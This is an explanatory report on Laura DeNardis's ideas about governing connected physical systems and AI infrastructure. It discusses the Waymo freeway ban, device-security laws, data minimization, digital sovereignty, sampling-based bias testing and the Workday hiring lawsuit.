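# Laura DeNardis on governing AI in physical and digital infrastructure

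## The internet as a control system for the physical world

Laura DeNardis (born 1966) is an American scholar of internet governance, the field that studies who makes the decisions that keep the internet running and shape what people can do on it. She trained as an engineer, with a bachelor's degree from Dartmouth and a master's from Cornell, then earned a doctorate at Virginia Tech in science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. She held a postdoctoral fellowship at Yale Law School and ran its Information Society Project. At American University she was a professor, an associate dean and faculty director of the Internet Governance Lab. She moved to Georgetown University in 2022 as the first holder of its chair in Technology, Ethics and Society, and became director of its Center for Digital Ethics the next year.

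DeNardis has presented her views on AI mostly in talks and short statements, but the theory behind them comes from an earlier book about connected objects. In *The Internet in Everything*, DeNardis (2020) argued that the internet had become a system for controlling physical things. The book's subtitle is "Freedom and Security in a World with No Off Switch".

### Why she counts design as governance

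DeNardis uses the word "governance" broadly. *Interplanetary Internet Governance* (DeNardis, 2023), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI about extending the internet into space, defines governance arrangements as "the technical design, institutional coordination, norms of behaviour and legal instruments" of the network. She adds that "internet governance" is an oxymoron if taken literally, because governments do only part of the governing. Companies, international organizations and engineering bodies also set standards, oversee the unique names and numbers that identify sites and devices, agree on how networks connect, and handle security.

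Technical design also belongs on that list, though most people would leave it out. An engineer who designs a protocol, the shared format in which machines exchange data, has to decide whether each message carries proof of who sent it. That decision binds everyone who uses the protocol, much as a law would, though almost none of them had a say in it. DeNardis writes that "Architectural constraints create political constraints" (page 52 of the 2020 book, as quoted in Hill's long review, *In Everything, Freedom for Whom?*). In the CIGI paper she calls design "an act of anticipatory governance", meaning an attempt to manage a technology while people still can.

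DeNardis makes two claims about technical choices. The first is that a technical choice changes who can do what, whether or not anyone meant it to. The second is that somebody's values or interests explain why the choice was made. She has some evidence for the second claim, since the people who write standards have usually worked for "corporations with a stake in the outcome" (page 147, quoted by Hill).

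A dispute over internet addresses illustrates how a technical design can have effects that its designers did not intend. DeNardis writes on page 77 that people could act anonymously online partly because internet identifiers are defined in software and not fixed to particular hardware. Hill, a former senior official at the International Telecommunication Union, disputes this history. He says engineers originally meant each device to have its own fixed address, and that temporary and shared addresses spread only because the supply ran short. If he is right, users gained some anonymity even though nobody chose it for its own sake. The claim about the effects of technical design would still hold, but the claim about its causes would need to be checked case by case. DeNardis's argument about physical systems depends mostly on the claim about effects.

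### From communication to control

DeNardis makes her main claim in the first of the book's three parts, "From Communication to Control". The second part covers privacy, security and interoperability (whether devices from different makers work together). In the third, she asks what happens to "internet freedom" and global governance once the network runs through physical objects.

Hill quotes DeNardis as writing, on page 3, that the internet is "no longer merely a communications system connecting people and information". It now also controls vehicles, home appliances, medical equipment and drones. She thinks this change may matter more than the shift from industrial to information society did. She prefers "cyber-physical systems" to the everyday term "Internet of Things" for systems in which computers and networks sense and act on the physical world.

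The difference between communicating and controlling is easiest to see in what she calls, on page 84, "a constant feedback loop of sensors and actuators". An actuator is a component that turns a digital command into a physical effect. Her phrase names the two ends of the loop, and ordinary engineering fills in the middle. Take a connected irrigation system:

1. A sensor in the soil measures moisture.
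2. A network carries the reading to a computer, which may sit in the farm's shed or in a data centre two countries away.
3. The computer compares the reading with a threshold and decides whether the field needs water.
4. The command travels back, and an actuator (here a motor on a valve) opens the pipe.

After the system waters the soil, the sensor takes another reading and the cycle repeats without human supervision. These systems do a lot of good. In *Laura DeNardis, The Internet in Everything*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, Falencik (2021) notes that the book credits them with reducing farms' use of water and pesticide.

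With a news site, a network outage means readers lose the news for an afternoon, but on the farm it can flood the field or dry out the crop. The valve stays where the last command left it, unless its designer gave it a default position for when commands stop arriving. By choosing that default, the designer governs the farm's watering during the outage. This is why DeNardis warns on page 4, in a passage Hill quotes, that outages now threaten daily functioning, "from the ability to drive a car to accessing medical care". A faulty reading or a forged command is worse than an outage, because it can move the valve while the network is working normally, when no one has an obvious reason to check.

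The word "control" fits some of DeNardis's examples better than others. Courteney O'Connor, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, mentions Fitbit watches whose data revealed the layout of military bases. That is a serious leak, but the watch only senses and reports, and doesn't operate anything physical like a brake or valve. The argument about physical safety applies to devices that carry out all four steps.

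### Every company a technology company

The loop also explains DeNardis's claim on page 60, again in Hill's quotation, that "all companies are now tech companies that gather and process digital data". Her example is the toy maker Mattel. A manufacturer that puts a microphone and a network connection in a doll has to run servers, look after recordings of children and send out security fixes long after the sale. A firm that has spent decades moulding plastic may have few people who know how to do any of this.

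Five years later she extended this point to AI. At a panel on 21 November 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rules of AI* (2025), she closed by saying that people should move on from thinking only about tech companies "to all firms being AI firms, and ask the same questions". She was drawing on her work with members of corporate boards.

Another panelist had already offered some evidence for this. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, which works with companies on AI governance, cited a survey by the law firm Littler in which about 82 percent of human-resources heads reported AI in their systems, while only 48 percent of general counsels knew about it. But these companies are "AI firms" in a weaker sense than the Mattel example suggests. The doll changes what Mattel sells, whereas software that sorts job applications may do real harm but doesn't control any physical device.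 The 2025 version covers far more firms than the 2020 one, so it is less useful to a regulator trying to identify which of them could physically hurt someone.

### When AI makes the decision

The book came out in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It mentions secret algorithms that make decisions affecting people's freedom (page 182, in Hill's quotation), but DeNardis's views on current AI have to come from later statements.

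Georgetown University's *Laura DeNardis Named Director of the Center for Digital Ethics* (2023) quotes DeNardis as saying that digital technologies "have leapt from two-dimensional screens into the physical world". She gave wirelessly connected cardiac devices and environmental sensors as examples, and said the stakes had grown from speech, economic growth and privacy to human safety, critical infrastructure and the food supply. These remarks were about digital technology in general. The piece mentions AI separately, listing it with the Internet of Things and quantum computing as technologies developing faster than law and ethics.

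The CIGI paper from the same year comes closer. DeNardis expects the internet to spread into very small spaces, such as devices inside the body, and very large ones, such as outer space, with "embedded artificial intelligence" in both. Her account of space also shows why a device might have to make decisions itself instead of relying on a distant computer. A signal between Earth and the orbiters around Mars takes five to twenty minutes each way. Equipment there cannot wait for instructions, so it needs its own memory, processing power and autonomy. A car has the same problem on a smaller scale, though this comparison is not hers. At 65 miles per hour it covers about 29 metres every second, so even a brief stall in the connection is too long when a lane is ending.

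Anyone can read a device's fixed irrigation rule, and an inspector can check it against every possible moisture level, but a trained model has no such rule to read. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency who sat on the same Council on Foreign Relations panel, listed four properties that make AI hard to govern: its outputs are probabilistic, its workings are opaque, it is in constant feedback with its users, and it has autonomy. He said societies have coped with each of these before, but not with all four together. His example of an old technology with feedback was irrigation.

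DeNardis also conceded there, in an answer about bias, that "there's no way to test every single outcome in AI." She suggested testing a sample, perhaps 1 or 5 percent. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, but when AI controls an actuator, some untested cases will first occur on a road or in a patient. She also pointed out that AI includes systems that can see. AI may therefore do both the sensing and the deciding, which makes it hard to tell from outside which of the two went wrong.

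### Waymo and the off switch

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. In November 2026 California stopped them from using its freeways. DeNardis published her book six years before these events, so this report's discussion of them applies her theory and is not her own analysis.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety".

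The trouble seems to lie in the sensor and the decision, and it was not new. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes earlier cases in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. When Waymo recalled 3,871 units of its driving system in June, NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, listed the component at fault as software that "may allow the vehicle to enter a closed freeway construction zone". That wording could mean that the software does not recognize the closure, or that it recognizes the closure but gives it too little weight. The Interstate 280 incident looks more like a failure to interpret, because a car that tries to get around a police vehicle has presumably detected the vehicle but not identified its purpose.

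What happened in November illustrates the network step least well. A taxi fleet needs a network to match cars with riders, but a lost connection is not given as the cause in any of the accounts. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) mentions a better example of an outage, videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power cut. Nothing suggests that the actuators, such as the brakes or steering, failed. They carried out the wrong plan. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), driving at speed through a construction zone makes collisions more likely. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

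So every part of the system was on and working, in the narrow sense, when the cars went where they should not. People then switched the freeway service off. The DMV could do so only in California, but Waymo, as Potter reports, also took its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. For this one service, "no off switch" is wrong, because the DMV and Waymo each had one.

These switches were not very good, though. The restriction came six days after the Route 101 incident, and city rides continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists in the cars. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway driving in May of that year, filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and returned to freeways by late July. Two more recalls followed the November ban. *Waymo issues double safety recall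 days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) connects them to closed freeway lanes and to traffic that people direct by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. The May pause stopped the service for a while, but the same fault, or a very similar one, came back.

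Switching off may also reduce safety. Waymo claims its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over their driverless miles. If the reduction is roughly similar on freeways, some passengers who went back to human drivers are now at greater risk.

The subtitle is probably best read as describing the whole network of connected systems, not any single service. Waymo has one owner and needs a permit, so there was a company to contact and a permit to restrict. Nobody holds a permit for all of a country's pacemakers, pumps and traffic signals. On that reading, the Waymo case doesn't undermine DeNardis's larger point, but it does show that whether a system has an off switch depends partly on whether the law required one before the system went into service.

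### Devices that nobody chose

Consumers can also refuse to buy connected devices. Falencik reads DeNardis as saying that these devices will intrude on people's lives whether they want them or not, and calls this "debatable". She writes that many of them are optional and so trivial that people may well reject them. Parents, for example, can think about security before they bring a smart toy home.

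She is right about much of the market. O'Connor's list of connected objects from the book includes footballs, light bulbs and refrigerators, and a household can do without the connected version of any of them. Even so, buyers may not know enough to refuse, since, as O'Connor points out, many people do not realize that their devices are online. The list also includes oxygen monitors, and O'Connor separately mentions implanted cardiac devices. A patient can decline an implant, but "optional" describes that choice poorly.

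Traffic cameras are also on the list, and drivers cannot opt out of them, so the objection does not apply there. Falencik's own review mentions licence-plate readers that help police find stolen cars, and sensors that flag leaks before they become environmental disasters. The people these systems affect did not buy them and cannot return them. The same is true of anyone who shares a freeway with a driverless taxi, or repairs one. The objection therefore narrows the "everything" in the book's title, mostly by excluding gadgets. It does not apply to the systems that cities, utilities and companies install on everyone's behalf, which include many of those in which a bad command to an actuator could kill someone.

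## Privacy and security as conditions of other rights

For most of the internet's history, people who campaigned for freedom online defined it as the free flow of information, meaning that no government should block a website and anyone should be able to publish. DeNardis thinks this definition leaves out too much, and that connected objects have made the omission dangerous.

DeNardis's argument starts with the business model of many companies that carry online content. They offer free services and rely on targeted advertising, so they must constantly collect personal data. Governments can then demand that data from them. The free flow of content therefore depends on a system that helps states watch people. DeNardis writes on page 182, in a passage Hill quotes, that tying freedom to content "preserves revenue structures of private ordering and fuels the surveillance state".

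Connected objects extend this data collection to the kitchen, the car and the body. Someone who knows that a device in the living room is listening may talk less freely there. Someone with an insulin pump needs security as well as privacy, because an intruder who can send commands to the pump can injure them. Speech, autonomy and safety therefore depend on privacy and security, and a person can lose all three even if no government blocks a website.

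Hill disputes one step in this argument, DeNardis's claim on page 66 that governments watch people mainly by asking companies for data. He takes Edward Snowden's leaks to show that the US government has "extensive and pervasive data collection capabilities" of its own. If he is right, companies that collected less would give agencies less to ask for, but the agencies could still tap the network. Encryption is the better defence against tapping. DeNardis (2015), in *Internet Architecture as Proxy for State Power*, cited the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers write many of the network's standards and regard pervasive surveillance as "a technical attack" that good design can at least make more expensive.

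### The trouble with "internet freedom"

In that essay DeNardis wrote that internet freedom "is no longer merely about content". By 2020 she had come to criticize the phrase itself. She titled one chapter of the book "The Internet Freedom Oxymoron", and in an interview for the New Books Network she called internet freedom a "somewhat fetishized ideal".

DeNardis's objection to the ideal of a free and open internet is partly political. The American version fits the country's free-speech tradition, but it also fits the aim of keeping American technology companies dominant (page 164, in Hill's quotation), and most internet users live outside the West. She also objects to the nostalgia of people who talk of restoring or preserving a free and open internet, as if one had existed, and proposes "progressively moving closer to freedom" instead (page 183). Hill agrees but wishes she had been harsher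 about the damage the old ideal did.

One of DeNardis's examples shows how badly defining freedom as the free flow of content can fail. On page 184 she asks whether a 3D-printed gun is a speech right. Under that definition it is, because the design is a file, regardless of what object the file is used to print.

But giving up the old ideal deprives her of an argument against government meddling. In 2015 she judged such meddling against the "invariants" of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the network's development. These are principles such as global reach and the freedom to launch an application without anyone's permission. In the book she says that architectural principles are not fixed and "Neither should they be fixed" (page 210). She can no longer object to a government's plan on the grounds that the internet has never worked that way, so she has to show that the plan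 would hurt people.

### Consent without a screen

Much privacy protection relies on notice and consent, in which a company publishes what it will do with people's data and people click a button to agree. DeNardis thinks this works poorly even on a screen. She writes that for connected objects, notice and choice "often do not apply at all" (p. 85).

A light bulb has nowhere to display its terms, and devices often record people other than the buyer. In *Worrisome Wifi*, an American University interview from before the book came out, DeNardis gives the example of visiting a friend's home for the Super Bowl while the friend's devices pick up everyone in the room. The guests have not agreed to any terms, even if the friend has.

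Peppet (2015) had already warned of this problem in the *Texas Law Review*, arguing that sensor devices "confuse notice and choice" and that sensor data are particularly hard to de-identify. Removing the name from a record of someone's movements does little to hide their identity if they are the only person who leaves a particular house at 5:40 every morning.

Hill accepts that traditional consent is difficult here but wants new methods that let people control their data "meaningfully", on the principle that the law should apply online as it does offline. This seems right for owners, since many devices need a phone app for setup, and the app can show them their options. It helps guests much less, because they would have to make these choices for every device in the house. A sign by the door would at least let them know about the devices, and DeNardis herself calls notice an absolute minimum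 (page 61). But a guest who keeps quiet because of the sign has still lost some freedom of speech.

### Collecting less

If people can't reliably refuse data collection, the alternative is to limit what companies may collect from anyone. DeNardis supports this by arguing that policymakers treat the advantages of mass data collection as a public good and the harms "as an individual problem" (page 88, quoted by Falencik). A regulator who weighs a whole region's water savings against one farmer's unease, for example, will favor the savings.

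DeNardis answers that privacy, like free expression, "has broad public purposes". She means only that other people benefit when someone has privacy, not that privacy is a public good in the economist's sense. For example, a source who cannot meet a reporter without being recorded may stay silent, and then readers don't learn what the source knows. Hill replies that advocates outside the United States have seen privacy this way all along.

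DeNardis proposes data minimization, by which she means collecting only what is "necessary for innovation and operational efficiency" (page 88). A connected thermostat needs the current temperature and perhaps a schedule, but not a five-year record of when the house was empty, and its maker has no operational reason to give an advertiser such a record. Minimization therefore has to cover storage and sharing as well as collection.

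The word "innovation" creates a loophole, because a company that trains AI models can claim that almost any record might improve a future model. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which DeNardis cites as a model, is stricter because it requires the data to be necessary for the purpose for which the company processes them.

She also says that constant data collection does a lot of social and economic good. Hill answers that her examples depend on the collection but not on the trade in data that now goes with it. That seems plainly true of the irrigation system, because the pump needs the moisture reading but can run without an advertiser having it.

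His larger complaint is that she neglects what he considers the most important emerging issue in internet governance, "the economic value of data and its distribution". Minimization doesn't settle that issue. An equipment maker might legitimately need readings from ten thousand fields to improve its software, and the farmers might get nothing for supplying them. This is a real gap in her account, but it concerns fairness rather than security, since paying people for recordings of their living rooms would not make the recordings any safer.

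### Why the market sells insecure devices

Privacy requires security, because even a company that collects very little data can have it stolen. Security alone doesn't ensure privacy, since a perfectly secure doll can still send everything it hears to its maker. In *Disinformation gets physical*, DeNardis (2020) calls cybersecurity "a great human rights issue of our time". American University's profile of her, *Cybersecurity Is a Human Rights Issue, Says AU Professor*, calls it "the greatest", which is harder to defend.

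The right to speak is DeNardis's best example of a right that depends on security. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over a huge number of connected devices and used them to flood major websites with false requests until real visitors could not get through. A newspaper can secure its own servers and still be knocked offline through other people's insecure cameras. She also worries about voting, since someone who tampered with sensors could fake a traffic jam or a storm on election day and keep people at home.

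On page 109 of the book, DeNardis calls the state of these devices "a market failure, a political failure, and a technical failure". The market failure combines two problems, which the European think tank interface separates clearly. Buyers cannot tell a secure device from an insecure one, so makers gain little by spending on security. When criminals use hijacked devices to attack a website, the harm falls on the website rather than on the devices' makers or owners. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Security and the Internet of Things*, made the same argument about video recorders that could help knock out Twitter, and concluded that only regulation would fix the problem.

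These problems affect different devices. When a hack would hurt the owners, as with car brakes, they would pay for safety if they could judge it. The Internet Society (2019) describes a November 2016 attack in Finland that cut off the heating in two buildings, where residents presumably understood why security matters. But when a cheap camera becomes part of a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), its owner may never notice. A label on the box helps people buying the first kind of device, but it does almost nothing about the cameras, because their buyers have no reason to pay extra to protect a stranger's website.

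DeNardis puts some responsibility on buyers, who she says should know a product's privacy and security policies (page 120). Hill makes the good point in reply that drivers check their tyre pressure, but nobody expects them to check the engineering of the brakes.

*Securing the internet of things means using markets, not mandates*, an opinion piece in the Washington newspaper The Hill, argues that market-driven measures are better suited than regulation to dealing with insecure devices. That is plausible for the information problem, since reviewers and certifiers can sell buyers the information they lack. It is much harder to see how a market would make a camera's owner care about the website.

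### Back doors and hoarded flaws

The failure is most clearly political when governments themselves add to the insecurity, for example by asking for back doors, which are deliberate openings in encryption that let an agency read encrypted data. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that investigators could miss vital information without such access. DeNardis acknowledged in 2015 that these proposals can be well meant, but anyone who finds or steals the key can use the same opening as the police. The Global Commission on Internet Governance, where she was director of research, recommended that governments not require back doors that weaken security.

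By 2020 DeNardis was asking how far back doors should go in physical devices, given the "enormous consequences of security problems" (page 121). Hill's answer is "never". Falencik takes the book to show a need for balance with law enforcement's access to data. Back doors do seem worse in these devices than in phones, because a thief who gets into the channel that carries commands can operate the device, while one who can read a camera's encrypted video gets the pictures. Someone could therefore consistently support back doors for the FBI in phones but oppose them in pacemakers.

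The other practice is stockpiling. An agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it, or keep it secret and use it for spying or attack. Falencik reports DeNardis's view that stockpiling is now the norm. The case for secrecy depends on nobody else finding the flaw or stealing the agency's tools, and Hill notes that attackers have already used malware leaked from US government stockpiles. He sees little left to debate and wants governments to disclose flaws immediately. An agency might reply that it would lose intelligence that its rivals would keep collecting, and a rule that binds only one side doesn't address that concern.

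### Separate systems

According to Falencik, DeNardis argues that fragmentation among connected devices, whose makers often use incompatible standards, can limit the damage from security weaknesses in global networks. If every lock ran the same software, for example, a single flaw would make all of them vulnerable.

In 2015 DeNardis warned against fragmentation, but she was discussing a network for communication. People in Ohio and Osaka benefit from being able to write to each other, but not from having their light bulbs connected to each other. She says that sensors on the American energy grid "should not be easily accessible in Russia" (page 211), and Hill adds that the reverse is also true.

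The protection probably comes more from separation than from incompatible standards. An owner can get most of it by keeping a device that follows common standards off the public internet. Incompatible standards also have a drawback. DeNardis acknowledges on page 145 that companies sometimes use proprietary designs to lock customers in. And many brands buy the same cheap components and software, so their products may vary less than they appear to.

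### AI on both sides

At the Council on Foreign Relations panel in November 2025, DeNardis said it was "now impossible to imagine cybersecurity without AI". Defenders use AI to spot patterns and detect floods of false requests. She could think of few areas that don't use it, offering "maybe some encryption" as an example.

Attackers also use AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that month that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, did 80 to 90 percent of the work. DeNardis cited that figure as a sign of where cybersecurity is heading. The figure does not measure damage, and the hackers got into only "a small number" of their targets.

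Cheaper labour still matters for her argument about markets, because AI agents may make it worthwhile to attack devices that never justified a skilled person's time. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws in their own products, but those that don't pay for the harm these flaws cause have little more reason to look than before. Vinh Nguyen said on the panel that even defenders hesitate to use AI tools because the tools are not yet secure.

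### What the law now requires

Britain has acted on part of the market-failure argument. Since April 2024, its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has barred makers of consumer connected products from giving every unit the same default password. It also requires them to explain how to report a flaw and to say how long security updates will last. The update rule gives buyers information they lacked, and the password rule also protects people other than the buyer, since botnets have often spread through default passwords. The rules do not cover data minimization.

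The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. It covers hardware and software that connect to another device or network, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Under these, a manufacturer that learns of a flaw attackers are exploiting must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Until now, disclosure has depended mainly on voluntary sharing, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). DeNardis had called voluntary self-regulation "inadequate in itself" (page 227), so on this point the EU has done what she wanted.

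From December 2027 the Act will also limit products to the data they need for their intended purpose, a stricter form of minimization than hers, and require makers to protect confidential data by means such as encryption. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a product on the market before that date generally comes under the Act only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The reporting duty is an exception, since it covers older products too and continues even after support ends. The maker of an old camera may therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are exploiting it, but not have to repair it.

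The Act does little about stockpiling. It obliges manufacturers, not intelligence agencies, to report flaws. In exceptional circumstances, the national response teams that receive the reports may also delay passing them to other countries' teams on what the European Commission calls "justified cybersecurity-related grounds". Allowing delays is sensible because a report about an unrepaired flaw is itself dangerous, but it means trusting governments to hold such information without using it.

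DeNardis's most frightening examples involve cars and medical devices, which fall largely outside the Act because the EU regulates their safety separately. The new duties will matter most for cameras, toys and baby monitors, whose owners have the least reason to pay for security that protects strangers.

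## Who controls AI infrastructure and who answers for its decisions

Device-security laws rely on regulators being able to find the manufacturer. This is harder with AI systems, because several companies usually supply the parts and another uses the result. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel in November 2025, DeNardis described even large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as "layers upon layers of technology". The layers include chips, data infrastructure, cloud services that rent out computing power, the models themselves, and the applications people use. All of this runs over the internet, so it also depends on network operators, satellites and the exchange points where networks pass traffic to each other. DeNardis said that a lot of the private governance of AI happens in this underlying infrastructure.

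### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a part of the infrastructure that lets whoever controls it block or change what others do. DeNardis's example is the domain name system. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the matching number on a server. A government that wants to block a site can order internet providers to return a false number, or none. The site keeps running, but those providers' customers can no longer find it by name. Engineers built the system to help people reach sites, and governments now use it to censor content and enforce copyright.

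DeNardis predicted on the panel that states will co-opt AI infrastructure too, for political ends unrelated to what people use the technology for. Cutting off a country's cloud services to win a dispute over fishing rights would be co-option in this sense, but denying chips to a rival to slow its military AI would not, because the aim is to prevent a particular use of the chips. She gave no example of such co-option for AI.

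Chokepoints can arise without anyone planning them. In *Infrastructural power*, Ortiz Freuler (2025) writes that in 2013 the only direct cable between South America and Europe had less than a tenth of the capacity of the cables between the United States and Europe. Brazil's traffic to Europe usually went through the United States because that route was fastest, and Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the National Security Agency was collecting data where the cables came ashore. Brazil then sped up work on another direct cable, with EU money. AI customers similarly gather at a few cloud providers because those have the most computing power to rent, but a country can't bypass these providers by laying one cable.

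DeNardis has also written a book about such conflicts with Fiona Alexander, Nanette Levinson and Francesca Musiani. *Geopolitics at the Internet's Core* is about the Internet Protocol, the specifications for addressing information and routing it to its destination. According to PITG's *Geopolitics at the Internet's Core*, Alexander's summary of the book, governments take an interest in the protocol for five reasons: the network can't work without it, the supply of addresses is finite, addresses can identify people, the system can serve as a chokepoint, and private bodies have handed out the addresses largely outside the market, which raises questions of legitimacy. The book also identifies eight "levers of power" and suggests that the framework could apply to other technologies.

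This only partly applies to AI. Advanced chips are essential and scarce, but companies sell them to whoever can pay, so the complaint about legitimacy has to be different. Different kinds of organizations also control the chokepoints. American University's *Nanette Levinson, Geopolitics at the Internet's Core* mentions Ukraine's request that Russia be cut off from the internet. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, refused. A company that owns an AI model has no comparable duty to stay neutral, and its home government can give it orders.

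Sabbah and Uziel (2026) note in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* that the internet's software layer rests on open standards, whereas a few firms own the foundation models that dominate the same layer of AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run cloud services and sell applications, so one company can control chokepoints in several layers. Models with downloadable weights weaken this control somewhat, because a developer can't take back a copy that someone already has.

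### Digital sovereignty

One defence against foreign chokepoints is to own the infrastructure. Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to control the data, networks or AI within its borders. A common tool, data localization, requires companies to keep certain data in the country. DeNardis expects more of both, but she said on the panel that the talk of sovereignty is "not matching how things actually work". She had made much the same point about data localization on page 201 of her 2020 book.

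With AI, for example, a country can require its hospitals to keep patient records on local servers and still need foreign chips to process the records, a foreign model to read them and a foreign company to send the updates.

Hill thinks DeNardis contradicts herself here, since the book argues elsewhere that technology should not blindly drive policy. He believes localization is possible with current technology and wants a serious discussion of its economics. His argument is stronger. If engineers' choices are a form of governance, as DeNardis says, then the way data crosses borders today is also a choice, and a government may prefer a different one. But the effect of localization is fairly modest. It gives a state servers that its own courts and police can reach, which may protect patients from a foreign government and expose dissidents to their own.

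Hill would give states a larger role. One of his examples is the certificate a browser uses to check that a website is genuine. DeNardis writes on page 157 that someone must certify the certifier, and so on without end. Hill answers that in the original design the chain would have ended at a body run or licensed by a national government. That ends the chain but creates a chokepoint. In 2019 Kazakhstan told residents to install a government certificate that let it read their encrypted traffic, and browser makers blocked it.

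Ortiz Freuler adds that warnings about a fragmented internet tend to protect those who already dominate it. The United States condemned India's early localization proposals but later urged governments to shut Chinese companies out of their networks. That was inconsistent, but it doesn't show that India's proposals were good. Brazil's cable supports his argument better, because it made the country less dependent by adding a connection.

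DeNardis's alternative is multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, engineers and civil society share rule-making, but she has doubts about that too. She writes on page 91 that privacy needs "multistakeholder solutions", but Hill also credits her with seeing that the model has become a fetishized ideal. The model appeals partly because its replacement might give non-democratic states more control. Sabbah and Uziel cite her among those who have shown how such states seek control of the internet through UN bodies where they have more influence, and they fear the same contest over AI.

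DeNardis also doesn't trust companies to govern themselves. She calls voluntary self-regulation inadequate and writes on page 199 that private-sector-led governance "has to be on the table for debate". When she asks on page 115 what makes this private governance legitimate, Hill answers "nothing, look at the mess". Figures that Miriam Vogel of EqualAI gave the panel suggest that voluntary effort hasn't got far with AI. In some surveys 80 to 90 percent of companies report using it, and in some only 11 percent report having controls or a framework in place. DeNardis and Hill seem to agree that governments must make rules for these companies, but they disagree about how much of the infrastructure a state should control itself.

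### What a small sample can find

Even a state that owned every layer would still have to work out who answers for a bad decision, and first somebody has to notice it. DeNardis told the panel that bias can enter an AI system in five places. She didn't work through an example, but an imaginary hiring tool shows how they differ:

- The data might come from past hires who were mostly under forty.
- The algorithm, taken here as the procedure that trains the model, might reward resemblance to current staff.
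- The model might learn to treat graduation year as a stand-in for age.
- The application might show recruiters only the top fifty candidates.
- In use, a recruiter might reject everyone with a low score, though the vendor offered the score only as advice.

She wants testing in all of these places, "hopefully through a human in the loop", meaning a person reviews what the system does. Nobody can check every output, so she suggested sampling perhaps 1 or 5 percent.

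A small random sample of decisions can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 10 of them are faulty. A 1 percent sample leaves out any particular faulty decision 99 percent of the time, so it leaves out all ten with a probability of about 0.99^10, or 0.90. That gives the reviewer roughly a 10 percent chance of seeing even one. With a 5 percent sample, the chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, the reviewer would have to check about 26,000 decisions and recognize the fault on sight.

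A common bias is much easier to catch. Suppose half of the 100,000 applicants are over forty, and the tool recommends 30 percent of the younger ones but only 20 percent of the older ones. A 1 percent sample would contain about 500 people from each group, and the tool would have recommended about 150 of the younger and 100 of the older. If the tool recommended both groups at the same rate, chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand samples.

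The reviewer has to count rejections, because someone who reads them one at a time may find each reasonable and never see the pattern. Human review works best on glaring individual errors, but a small sample will usually miss these when they are rare.

The number of cases checked should also be fixed, rather than the percentage. A few thousand cases are enough to measure a common bias, whether the system makes a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figure of more than 356 million applications through one company's recruiting software in 2024. Checking one percent of them, about 3.56 million, at a minute each would take about 30 people a year, and most of that work would add little to what the first few thousand cases had shown.

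DeNardis's proposal is a decent way to test whether a system treats groups differently. It can't show that a system is free of rare, serious faults, and it won't find most of the people those faults have harmed. For a system that operates brakes or valves, testers also need to seek out dangerous situations before the system goes into service. Testers can't tell from a gap in the final decisions alone which of the five places caused it. They could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, for example by submitting the same résumé with two different graduation years.

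DeNardis also said that the biases come from people and would still exist without the AI. That is true, but a biased recruiter affects one employer's applicants. If hundreds of employers use the same biased tool, the same person may lose out at all of them.

### The Workday case

An audience member, general counsel at the electrical-equipment company Legrand, raised a lawsuit about this issue. He said that a California court had found Workday's hiring software biased, that a man had been turned down by over a hundred companies because he was African American, and that Workday "lost that case". He added that the court had certified it as a class action. His account was inaccurate, but neither Vogel nor DeNardis corrected it when they answered him.

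Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer rejected him. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let him notify other applicants over forty so that they could join his age-discrimination claim in a collective action, which covers only people who opt in (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). For this preliminary certification, Mobley had to meet a test "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". Lin did not find that the software had discriminated against anyone, and her order did not extend to the race claim.

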